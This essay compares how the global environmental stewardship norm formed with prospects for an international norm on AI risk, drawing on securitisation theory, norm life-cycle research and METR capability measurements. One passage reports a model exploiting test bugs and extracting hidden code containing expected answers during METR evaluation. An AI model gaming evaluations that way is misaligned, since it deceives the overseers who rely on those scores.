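Scientists and campaigners raised the alarm about both the environment and AI, which helps an AI norm because governments seldom take up a new duty without outside pressure. Environmental scientists also showed that the science doesn't have to be settled first. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (Katzenstein, 2025) draws on the political scientist Bentley Allan, who found that climate scientists gained influence without resolving the large uncertainties about how much the planet would warm, when, and with what results. They did so by presenting climate change as a security problem with uncertain but possibly catastrophic consequences. AI researchers now make a similar argument.

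The environmental movement could also promise its supporters visible improvements, such as a cleaner river. A successful movement for AI safety would mostly prevent disasters, and voters rarely reward that. Campaigners might win more support by attacking harms people already experience, such as fraud, but rules against fraud would not necessarily restrain the most dangerous systems.

The harm crosses borders in both cases, which also helps. Just as Sweden could not stop its acid rain alone, no government can protect its citizens by itself from a virus that somebody abroad designs with the help of AI. Turobov, Coyle and Harding warn in *Moving beyond competition*, a policy paper from Cambridge, that powerful models are becoming available to non-state actors without much infrastructure. Every government therefore has a reason to ask what other governments permit. But it is harder to know whom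 to complain to than it was with acid rain. Pollution follows winds and rivers, so a country usually knows which neighbour to blame, while an attack by AI agents could come from anywhere.

In both cases, companies cause the problem and lobby over the solution. DuPont backed limits on CFCs when substitutes were within reach, so it could expect to sell those instead. An AI company that gives up a dangerous capability may have nothing equivalent to sell, and could lose its customers to a competitor that keeps the capability. It is better off under a rule that binds everyone than giving up the capability alone. This helps explain how the head of a laboratory can sincerely ask for restraint while his company carries on, but it also means industry support for a norm depends on governments acting first.

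Poorer states fear that AI safety rules will block their development, as they feared environmental rules would. Money and longer deadlines eased those earlier fears, but an AI bargain would be harder to design because poorer states want the technology itself. The ozone fund paid for refrigerators that did not harm the ozone layer, whereas a government that shares its most capable AI models also spreads their dangers.

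Rich countries could still share narrower uses of AI. Turobov and colleagues studied 714 documents that the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO issued between 2016 and March 2024, and identified farming, education, health care, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity as the most promising fields for cooperation. The trade documents mention systems that send farmers weekly advice and market prices, for example. Sharing such systems might satisfy a country that wants better harvests, but probably not one that worries about depending on American or Chinese companies.

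### A few companies in two countries

Pollution comes from farms, cars, homes and factories everywhere, while a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. Katzenstein puts global spending on AI in 2021 at $80 billion, half of it in the United States and a quarter in China, and spending has grown enormously since.

This concentration makes control easier. Inspectors would need to watch a limited number of companies and data centres instead of millions of chimneys, an advantage the ozone treaties also had. But the concentration also makes a universal norm harder to establish. Every government had its own rivers and forests, so the environmental duty required something of all of them, and environment ministries spread across the world. A duty to control dangerous AI developed under one's own authority requires almost nothing of most governments today,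 so endorsing it gives them little standing to press the United States and China.

The political scientist Nathan Sears proposed that a state is a great power if its capabilities could threaten humanity's existence. According to *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum that collects summaries of his work, he measured eight leading states against this standard for nuclear war, climate change and AI, and only China, Russia and the United States met it. Sears thought this gave them a different responsibility from everyone else, and he discussed whether they could manage such threats together.

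On this reasoning, AI stewardship would more plausibly begin as a form of great power management than as a duty of all governments. The environmental norm, by contrast, began with a resolution that Sweden proposed and every UN member accepted. A norm that starts with two or three powers would need fewer states to agree, but it would depend entirely on relations between those powers.

### Military and economic advantage

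The comparison fails most seriously because AI strengthens the states that lead in it. Turobov et al. describe the common view of an "AI Cold War", in which any progress by one country weakens its rival. Governments accepted environmental stewardship without judging it in terms of such rivalry, and it left the balance of power almost unchanged. An AI norm with any force would affect that balance more, because it might require a government to hold back a system that its rival was about to finish.

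Environmental rules, like limits on AI, affected competition between countries. The US Senate refused to accept climate limits that did not apply to China and India, and coal and oil have been sources of national power for two centuries. But a country that cut its emissions risked higher prices and the loss of some factories, while a government that believes a lead in AI could decide a war will see restraint as a danger to the state itself. The similarity is also little reason for optimism about AI, since the environmental norm has been weakest on climate, where the competitive stakes were highest.

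Turobov and her colleagues consider the zero-sum view itself a threat to stability, and hope that cooperation in one field will spread to harder ones. Farming and health care look promising mainly because nobody expects them to decide a war, so success there would be little evidence that states could cooperate on frontier models. Their choice of cybersecurity is more surprising, because the same skills can find weaknesses in a friend's network or an enemy's.

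### Forecasts and sudden damage

People could see and smell the damage that created the environmental movement, whereas the gravest AI harms are forecasts. But the early bans on CFC sprays also rested on a forecast, and Katzenstein notes that the controversies over nuclear winter and the ozone hole in the 1980s raised the possibility of human extinction. By then, however, earlier, visible damage had led the richest countries to create environment agencies and laws, and had made voters concerned about the environment. Governments and voters have had no such preparation for forecasts about AI, and the break-ins of 2026, though real, were very small compared with the disasters that researchers predict.

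People can also believe a forecast without treating it as a priority. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarises *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a study of the atomic bomb published in the *European Journal of International Relations*. According to the summary, surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They tended to see it as a worry for the distant future or as something they could do nothing about.

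Governments have had time to correct environmental rules, as they did when the ozone treaties' first limits on CFCs proved too weak. A bad enough AI accident might leave nobody able to tighten the rules. Environmental damage can also be permanent, as when a species goes extinct, but it usually builds up over decades and gives some warning.

The 2026 study complicates this problem. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a state risk, which grows the longer we stay in a dangerous situation, and a transition risk, which ends once we have passed through it. Nuclear war is a state risk. Many people treat superintelligent AI as a transition risk because they think we would be safe once somebody had built it properly. The study questions this view because making AI safe may be a messy, continuing effort and a solution may not last. If so, the danger could be high over a long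 period but look acceptable in any single year, and each government would have a reason to leave it to the next.

Delay matters because of the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is, and by the time they agree, so much depends on it that it is hard to remove. When the first atomic bombs were built, Truman was only half persuaded that they called for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, similarly argues that uncertainty and unequal capacities make cooperation on new technologies very hard at first, and that the technologies become embedded while these obstacles shrink.

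Stewardship of AI does have the advantage of an earlier start. Governments took up climate change after more than a century of building their economies on coal and oil. They began discussing the dangers of AI while companies were still working out how to use it, so they have at least a chance to act before their economies come to depend on it.

### Is AI a shared fate?

In *The transformation of global international society and the security agenda*, an interview from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, Buzan (2020) distinguished two kinds of common threat. The first is a shared fate, which no state can escape individually, such as a pandemic, climate change, rising seas or a large rock from space. The second, which includes terrorism, nuclear proliferation and migration, also affects many states at once, but a state can use these threats against its enemies. During the European migration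 crisis of 2015, some people accused Russia of destabilizing the Middle East to put pressure on Europe. Buzan thought it hardly mattered whether this was true, because the accusation alone could turn a common problem into an ordinary quarrel between rivals.

Buzan did not discuss AI in the interview, so applying his distinction to AI is an inference. AI seems to fall on both sides of the distinction, depending on the risk.

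| AI risk | Could a state escape it alone? | Could a state use it against a rival? | Closest example in Buzan's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of an extremely capable system | No | Hardly, since nobody would be directing it | A rock from space |
| Somebody uses AI to create a pandemic virus | Probably not | Only with great danger to itself | COVID-19 |
| Terrorists obtain a model that helps them kill | Partly, through policing | Yes, by supplying or sheltering them | Terrorism |
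| AI agents attack power grids and banks | Partly, through better defences | Yes | Terrorism |
| Armies gain a decisive lead from AI | Only by keeping up | Yes, that is the purpose | Traditional military rivalry |

The case for treating AI as a common duty is strongest for the risks of loss of control and engineered pandemics. A state gains nothing by winning a race to build a system it cannot control. A norm limited to these risks would therefore be easier to establish than one covering all dangerous AI, and leaders could accept it without liking or trusting one another. Military uses probably need older methods, such as arms control between particular rivals.

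The same model can pose several of these risks. An agent skilled enough to run a research laboratory may also be able to break into a ministry's computers, so a government cannot easily submit its most dangerous systems for inspection while keeping its most useful ones secret. A coal-fired power station also combines benefits with a shared danger, but a government cannot use it to attack an enemy.

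Even an obvious shared fate does not guarantee cooperation. Buzan wrote that nobody can escape shared diseases, "but there is room for choice about how we respond to them". He observed that some people responded to COVID-19 by calling for joint institutions, while others wanted to keep any vaccine for themselves or blamed China for the disease. He thought blame was becoming the dominant response, and that the pandemic was helping to create something like a cold war between China and the West.

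### Sears on failed emergencies

Sears used securitisation theory, which Buzan helped to develop, to examine how often states had chosen to respond together. The theory holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience accepts extraordinary measures in response. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws on Sears, uses an example to show that the number of deaths does not decide what counts as security. Few people would expect a country to bomb a power station across the border because its smoke killed ten people a year. If a missile fired from across the same border killed five, bombing the launch site would seem a natural response.

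The thing under threat is usually a state. When it is something larger, such as humanity, the term is macrosecuritisation. Sears asked why attempts at macrosecuritisation so often fail. He counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak presented something as a threat to humanity and proposed a way out, but states did not do enough to reduce the danger.

*Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten cases from a dissertation. States had at least partial success with four: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. The other six were the international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign for a climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

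Sears found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or competed. No world authority can declare an emergency on behalf of humanity, so the great powers in effect decide for everyone. In each case, their leaders could see the danger as the technology or damage itself, which threatened all people and called for mutual restraint, or as a rival getting ahead. When they feared the rival more, they put national power first, and the attempt to treat the danger as a common emergency failed.

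Sears named three conditions that influence which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, what powerful groups at home want, and what leaders believe about the threat. These conditions help explain the three cases he studied in depth. During the negotiations over atomic energy, from 1942 to 1946, the wartime alliance was breaking up and one side had a weapon that the other urgently wanted. When states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, between 1968 and 1972, the superpowers had settled into a rough balance, and President Nixon had renounced biological weapons, which his advisers thought added little to a nuclear arsenal. In the third case, AI since 2014, China's rise has made the distribution of power less stable, and companies and armed forces in both China and the United States want to move fast. The beliefs of leaders are probably the easiest condition to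 change.

Rivalry does not clearly explain every case. States also failed to prevent biodiversity loss, which threatens nobody's military position. A simpler explanation, that great powers agreed when they had to give up little, fits several cases about as well. They kept their own nuclear weapons while stopping others from acquiring them, gave up biological weapons they hardly needed, and replaced CFCs. Nuclear winter is harder to explain this way, since the superpowers later made deep cuts in their arsenals, though they had other reasons for the cuts. Either explanation is discouraging for AI, which great powers both compete over and value highly.

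Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer another explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, which examines the 1940s talks on atomic energy and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. They argue that policy makers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" threats to humanity, which roughly means treating them as a lasting condition instead of an emergency that must end. If they are right, friendlier relations between Washington and Beijing would help less than Sears's theory implies.

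In his tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) questioned the list of cases. He doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme became the largest in history. He also noted that the list omits the control of anti-ballistic missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these defences, because each side's defences would have pushed the other to build more weapons. This may be the most encouraging precedent for AI, since two hostile powers gave up a technology that both thought valuable. The agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

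It is also too early to record AI as a failure, since Sears finished his dissertation before the Bletchley summit. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analysed 25 statements by government agencies, scientific organisations and the media, and found two kinds of language, one that named adversaries and justified extraordinary measures and another that described risks ordinary regulation could prevent. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises a prominent example of the first kind, *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. It counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in his text, and warns that such writing helps to create the race it describes.

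The environmental norm also qualifies Sears's finding. Sears counted global warming and biodiversity loss as failures because he asked whether states took extraordinary action that matched the danger. Falkner asked whether states accepted a duty, and so treats the treaties on both problems as part of the rise of a deep norm. States built environmental stewardship largely through ordinary politics, with agencies, conferences and reports. AI stewardship could grow in the same way without anyone declaring an emergency, although action under such a norm can still fall far short of the danger, as it has on climate change.

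### Would a looming catastrophe help?

Falkner writes that a global ecological catastrophe that threatened the survival of states would require a joint response "that pushes aside all concern for relative gains", meaning concern over whether a rival gains more than oneself. He compares such a catastrophe to the threat of a major asteroid strike. He is setting out the realist view here, which holds that only such a catastrophe could make environmental protection an imperative for the whole system.

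Governments could cooperate more easily against an asteroid than on AI. Astronomers in every country can calculate the same orbit, so governments would soon agree on whether it was coming, and nobody builds an asteroid or profits from its approach. AI experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and the companies that might cause one become more valuable with each advance. The 2026 study quotes an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of stopping the race, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

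So the catastrophe would have to look certain before it happened, or else be large enough to frighten governments without destroying them. Buzan's hopes for the climate depend on similar luck. A smaller disaster could also make things worse if governments blamed each other's laboratories, as happened with COVID-19.

### Who speaks for humanity?

Some scholars distrust the appeal to humanity even when it works. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears's proposal that security policy should protect humankind instead of nations. They object that "humanity" is not a neutral description. People have fought over who belongs to it, and colonisers classed some peoples with nature, as savages. Speaking of humanity as a single endangered group also hides how unequally people are exposed to extreme risks and contribute to them.

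Hobson and Corry's larger concern is that whoever defines humanity's interest also chooses how to protect it. They fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which is only a possibility of future harm. Emergency powers against a threat can end when it passes, but there is always another risk to guard against. Their example is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention might allow small groups to destroy civilisation. They say this idea leads towards surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive policing.

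Sears had come to share part of this doubt. Belfield quotes a message in which Sears admitted that his own work had papered over differences to create a "humanity" and asked who defines the word and for what purpose.

The objection has some force for AI too. Colonial powers claimed to rule for the good of others, and a government could now claim to act for humanity while denying chips to its rivals and keeping its own models secret. Poor countries helped negotiate the Stockholm Declaration and run UNEP, which partly answers the objection for environmental stewardship. The arrangements that come closest to controlling frontier AI are promises by six American executives and a dialogue between two governments, and no one else has a say in either.

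But dropping the language of humanity would probably leave national security as the main alternative, which Sears's cases suggest is more dangerous. What the language is used to justify matters more than whether it is used. An emergency gives a government extra powers, whereas stewardship, at least in principle, limits what the holder of a dangerous technology may do and makes it answer to others. Hobson and Corry's criticism is therefore strongest against a stewardship norm under which the strongest states inspect everyone but themselves.

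## How long do deep norms take to form, and how does that compare with AI progress?

An AI norm that grows through ordinary politics, as the environmental norm did, will need time. Falkner expects deep change in the rules of international society to be "slow-paced, drawn-out and contested", and by that standard he calls the rise of environmental stewardship "comparatively rapid". By his dates, it still took most of the twentieth century, while AI developers release stronger models every few months.

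### The life cycle of a norm

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) give the best-known account of how norms spread. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, and describe three stages in its development, which are emergence, cascade and internalisation.

While a norm is emerging, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and came away determined to protect the wounded. He helped found what became the Red Cross, which had to convince generals to stop treating captured doctors as spoils of war.

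A cascade begins once enough governments have accepted the norm. Others follow, often without a domestic campaign, because their leaders want approval abroad or legitimacy at home. The norm is internalised when people stop arguing about it, as they have about whether women should vote.

Women's suffrage spread slowly at first, then much faster. Activists met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. All of them did so under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations. Some 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years, many without such pressure.

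Twenty countries were then about a third of all states, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts below that share. The land mine ban also fits this pattern. About 60 governments supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the Ottawa treaty that December. It also matters which states accept a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its aim without that state. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support for the ban in 1997 mattered more than that of a country without any.

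The rule of a third is rough. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. They suggest treating a treaty's entry into force as a sign of tipping, but diplomats negotiate how many ratifications that requires, and the Montreal Protocol needed only eleven. Brown, in a set of notes on the article titled *Finnemore and Sikkink*, complains that it is tautological because it explains slavery by a belief in slavery. Finnemore and Sikkink partly answer this by looking for norms in the reasons governments give, separately from what governments do. The United States kept its landmines in Korea but felt obliged to explain why, so it evidently recognised the norm against them. Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True objected in 2012 that the life cycle treats a norm as a finished product that states either take or leave, although its content keeps changing as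 it spreads. The environmental norm that poor countries accepted at Rio was certainly different from the one they had distrusted before Stockholm.

A third of the UN's 193 members is 65 countries. Twenty-eight countries backed the Bletchley Declaration, which includes a warning of catastrophe. The New Delhi declaration probably had more than 65 backers, but it contains no duty for states to adopt. The critical states for AI are the United States and China, and neither has accepted a general duty to others.

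### Five norms and their dates

How long a norm takes to form depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. The table uses the first organised campaign, the first general international commitment, and the point when almost every state had accepted it.

| Norm | First campaign | Formal adoption | Near-universal acceptance | Total years | Total on another choice of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
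| Environmental stewardship | 1910 | 1972 | 1992 | 82 | 27, starting with the mass movement of about 1965 |
| Abolition of slavery | 1787 | 1926 | 1981 | 194 | 103, for the slave trade alone, ending in 1890 |
| End of colonial rule | 1900 | 1960 | 1975 | 75 | 186, from Haiti's independence in 1804 to Namibia's in 1990 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 1945 | 1968 | 1995 | 50 | 37, starting with Ireland's proposal to the UN in 1958 |
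| Ozone protection | 1974 | 1987 | 2009 | 35 | 18, ending when India joined in 1992 |

The environmental norm began to form with Paul Sarasin's speech on protecting nature worldwide. The abolition campaign began in 1787, when a group of mostly Quaker activists founded a society in London to end the slave trade. The Slavery Convention of 1926 committed its parties to end slavery, though only progressively, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it in law. Many people remained enslaved there and elsewhere, so 1981 marks acceptance of the norm rather than the end of slavery.

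The norm against colonial rule developed over about 75 years. The first Pan-African Conference met in London in 1900, the General Assembly declared in 1960 that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and Portugal, the last large holdout, gave up its African colonies by 1975. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb were warning about its spread in 1945. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and in 1995 its parties, by then more than 170 states, extended it indefinitely. For ozone, the process took 35 years, from Molina and Rowland's paper in 1974 to 2009, when Timor-Leste's ratification made the Montreal Protocol universal.

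The estimate of how long environmental stewardship took to become a norm varies threefold with the starting date. Falkner's history supports either choice, because he finds roots in the nineteenth century but a real political movement only in the 1960s. The adoption date is also debatable. ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, sorts international norms by era and puts climate change, biodiversity and cross-border pollution in the 1990s and 2000s. That would place formal adoption near Rio instead of Stockholm. ODNI lists AI as a nascent norm, alongside cyber warfare, data privacy and biotechnology.

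Norms seem to be forming faster. Finnemore and Sikkink proposed this as a hypothesis in 1998, crediting better communications and the growth of international organisations, especially the UN. They compared women's suffrage, which took eighty years to emerge as a norm and forty to cascade, with the campaign on violence against women, which went from emergence to cascade in under twenty.

The newest norm in the table took the least time, which seems to support them. But a norm whose campaign began in 1974 could appear there only if it succeeded within about fifty years. The table leaves out recent campaigns that will take a century or fail, which makes recent norms look quicker than they are. The temperance movement shared many activists with the suffrage movement, but its norm never reached a tipping point.

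The ozone and nuclear norms are also narrower than the others. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish a norm, which is a single standard, from an institution, which is a collection of rules and practices that fit together. Protecting the ozone layer is close to a single standard, and inspectors can count chemicals and bomb fuel. A primary institution in the English School sense is much broader. If AI stewardship is to become one, the histories of abolition, decolonisation and the environment are better guides. By the table's dates, even the quickest of these took 75 years.

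### How fast AI is improving

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. METR times skilled people doing software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is much shorter. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's figures as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

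METR (2026) says its original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After METR revised its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 came out at 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the older chart. The estimates differ partly because they cover different years, and METR adds that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

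The recent values are the least certain because estimating the curve requires some tasks that a model fails, and the best models now solve nearly all of METR's test tasks. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tests could not reliably measure anything above that. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

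Cheating adds to the difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's result depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

METR published a new version on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The full title of its post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

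Models did much worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics doubt that the time horizon is a good guide to how AI performs on real work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the May figures, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR chose tasks that a computer could mark and that had few penalties for mistakes, and that it based its human completion times on a small and biased sample.

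Figures from inside the companies support part of this criticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with how AI performs on tasks that researchers at Google and OpenAI give it. He finds that AI can complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for badly posed tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

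OpenAI's figures look better at a lower standard of reliability. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its staff give the agents. The agents still fail at more than half of the tasks in both groups, but their success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in well under a year.

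AI progress may be speeding up, because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions of four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their main conclusion, that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

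Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and says the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

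Forecasts vary even more than measurements. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects some of the most alarmed. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now thinks that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of somebody overthrowing the government. The magazine calls these forecasts outliers and says that even most people who fear AI takeover expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

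In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. In a late 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That survey is old by the field's standards, and many respondents may have changed their minds. Still, a government seeking expert advice today could get forecasts ranging from next year to the 2040s.

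### Doublings and diplomacy

At a doubling time of four months, the seven years before Stockholm, when the mass environmental movement formed, would contain 21 doublings. The twenty years from Stockholm to Rio would contain 60.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 7 years | Doublings in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 29 | 82 |
| 3.6 months | 23 | 67 |
| 4 months | 21 | 60 |
| 7 months | 12 | 34 |

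Twenty-one doublings multiply a quantity by 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. A model that can now do a 40-hour task could then do an 84-million-hour task, which is about 42,000 years of full-time work for one person. After 60 doublings, it would be about 23 quadrillion years.

These numbers are not reliable forecasts. There are no tasks of that length to test a model on, and we can't infer twenty years of progress from a trend of a few years. Chips, electricity, money or data could run short. The horizon also measures ability at only one kind of work, and a model can become dangerous long before it could do a thousand years of programming, or never become dangerous. Norms also don't need to grow at the same rate as a benchmark. The sentence in the Stockholm Declaration on the duty of all governments hasn't gone out of date, though industry has changed enormously since 1972.

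The arithmetic does show that AI is progressing faster than deep norms form, even on the slowest estimate. Twelve doublings in seven years would still mean a 4,096-fold increase. Naam's criticism changes this less than one might expect, because he notes that even a hundredfold gap between the benchmark and real work amounts to about seven doublings. At four months each, that is a little over two years, but only if real work improves as fast as the benchmark, and he thinks it doesn't.

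When governments met at Bletchley in November 2023, GPT-4 was still close to the best model anyone had, with a time horizon of about 4 minutes. When they met in New Delhi in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, though METR gives a wide range for that figure. That is roughly a 180-fold increase in 27 months. Over the same period, the summit declarations went from warning of catastrophe to not using the word "risk".

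Rapid AI progress does the most harm to rules that specify something technical. A treaty that limited models above a certain capability might be obsolete before enough countries had ratified it. The Paris Agreement and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both run on five-year cycles. If models' time horizons double every four months, they double 15 times in five years, a 32,768-fold increase. Even at a yearly conference, delegates would be discussing models with eight times the time horizon of those discussed the year before.

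### What speeds a norm up

Shock can make governments act quickly. On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. The first, which came into force a month later, requires a state to notify other countries of a nuclear accident and give them the time, the place and the data they need to protect their people. The second lets a state ask for experts and equipment after a nuclear accident, and sets out in advance who directs them and who pays.

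Governments acted quickly after Chernobyl partly out of horror, but also because they already had guidelines to work from. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had drafted guidelines on reporting accidents and on mutual assistance, and published them in 1984 and 1985. Few governments showed any interest in making them binding until Chernobyl changed their minds in 1986. Negotiators in Vienna then needed only about four weeks that summer to turn the guidelines into conventions.

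The duty was also easy to accept, because reporting an accident didn't require a government to run its reactors any differently. The Soviet Union had good reason to agree, since its silence had done so much damage to its reputation. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons was not compulsory, but the states that had these weapons promised to do it voluntarily.

Governments have some of the same ingredients for AI. The proposed American–Chinese incident channel, national AI institutes' tests and AI companies' safety thresholds could all serve as drafts of future rules. A rule on reporting AI incidents would be the easiest to adopt after an accident, so it would be useful to write one now.

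Framework treaties also save time, because governments can agree on a general aim and regular meetings before they settle the hard questions. The Montreal Protocol came only thirty months after the ozone convention. But the Kyoto Protocol came five years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement came 23 years after it.

Another advantage of a framework treaty for AI is that it could state a lasting duty and leave the technical thresholds to a body able to revise them every few months. That body would need the power to change them without new ratification, and states have given environmental conferences this power only for limited matters.

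A new norm also spreads more easily if it resembles an old one. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the ban on chemical weapons drew strength from an older ban on poison, and that campaigners against female circumcision made little headway until they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people also spread well, especially when the chain from cause to harm is short. A norm against AI-designed pandemic viruses would have both advantages, since states have already renounced biological weapons and everyone understands disease. For loss of control over a superintelligent system, there is no older ban to extend, and the chain of causes is long and disputed.

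New norms can form without great powers leading. Petrova, a political scientist in Barcelona, studied the treaties against land mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which the United States, Russia and China all opposed. She argues that new norms can take off because of such opposition, not just despite it, when campaigners and a group of leading states work together. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to return and sign a land mine ban, and they did so 14 months later.

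Countries could also take this route for AI, and it might suit the many that want a say in it. But a ban on land mines does some good even if the largest armies stay out, since a field in Cambodia or Angola is safer when local forces stop laying mines there. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would cover very few of the systems that worry people.

### Fast treaties and deep norms

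Governments can agree on a treaty quickly even when the norm behind it isn't deep. The first conventions after the Chernobyl accident took five months, but governments needed eight years to agree on one about how they run their reactors. That 1994 convention relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, without inspectors or penalties. Governments accepted a duty to report accidents long before they accepted that others could judge whether they were being careful.

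The duty to report nuclear accidents, which formed quickly, has also proved easy to evade. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and French and German scientists traced it to the region around the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source, and no government has reported an accident that could explain the cloud.

Land mines are a harder test, because Finnemore and Sikkink used them to show how fast a norm cascade could be. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the Ottawa treaty and had left by early 2026. Lithuania also left the convention on cluster munitions. These states, among the most law-abiding in the world, gave up the norm when they thought they might need the weapon.

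Still, each of them explained its decision at length and blamed the Russian threat. Judged by what governments say when a norm is inconvenient, the norm against mines is badly weakened but still exists. The comparison with AI is uncomfortable, though, because governments expect far more military value from AI than they ever did from land mines.

The four-part test separates the two kinds of agreement fairly well. A treaty agreed quickly supplies a stated norm and a secondary institution. Changes within states and adjustment by older institutions come later, if they come at all, and nothing in the cases above suggests that a shock can speed them up much. But a treaty can start the process if Spandler is right that organisations reshape the norms that underlie them.

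### Slowing AI

If norms can't be made to form much faster, the other remedy is to slow AI down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a voluntary, worldwide slowdown, which he hopes would gain an extra year or two. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the proposal, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed with it. Christiano goes further, wanting a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and security are in a much better state.

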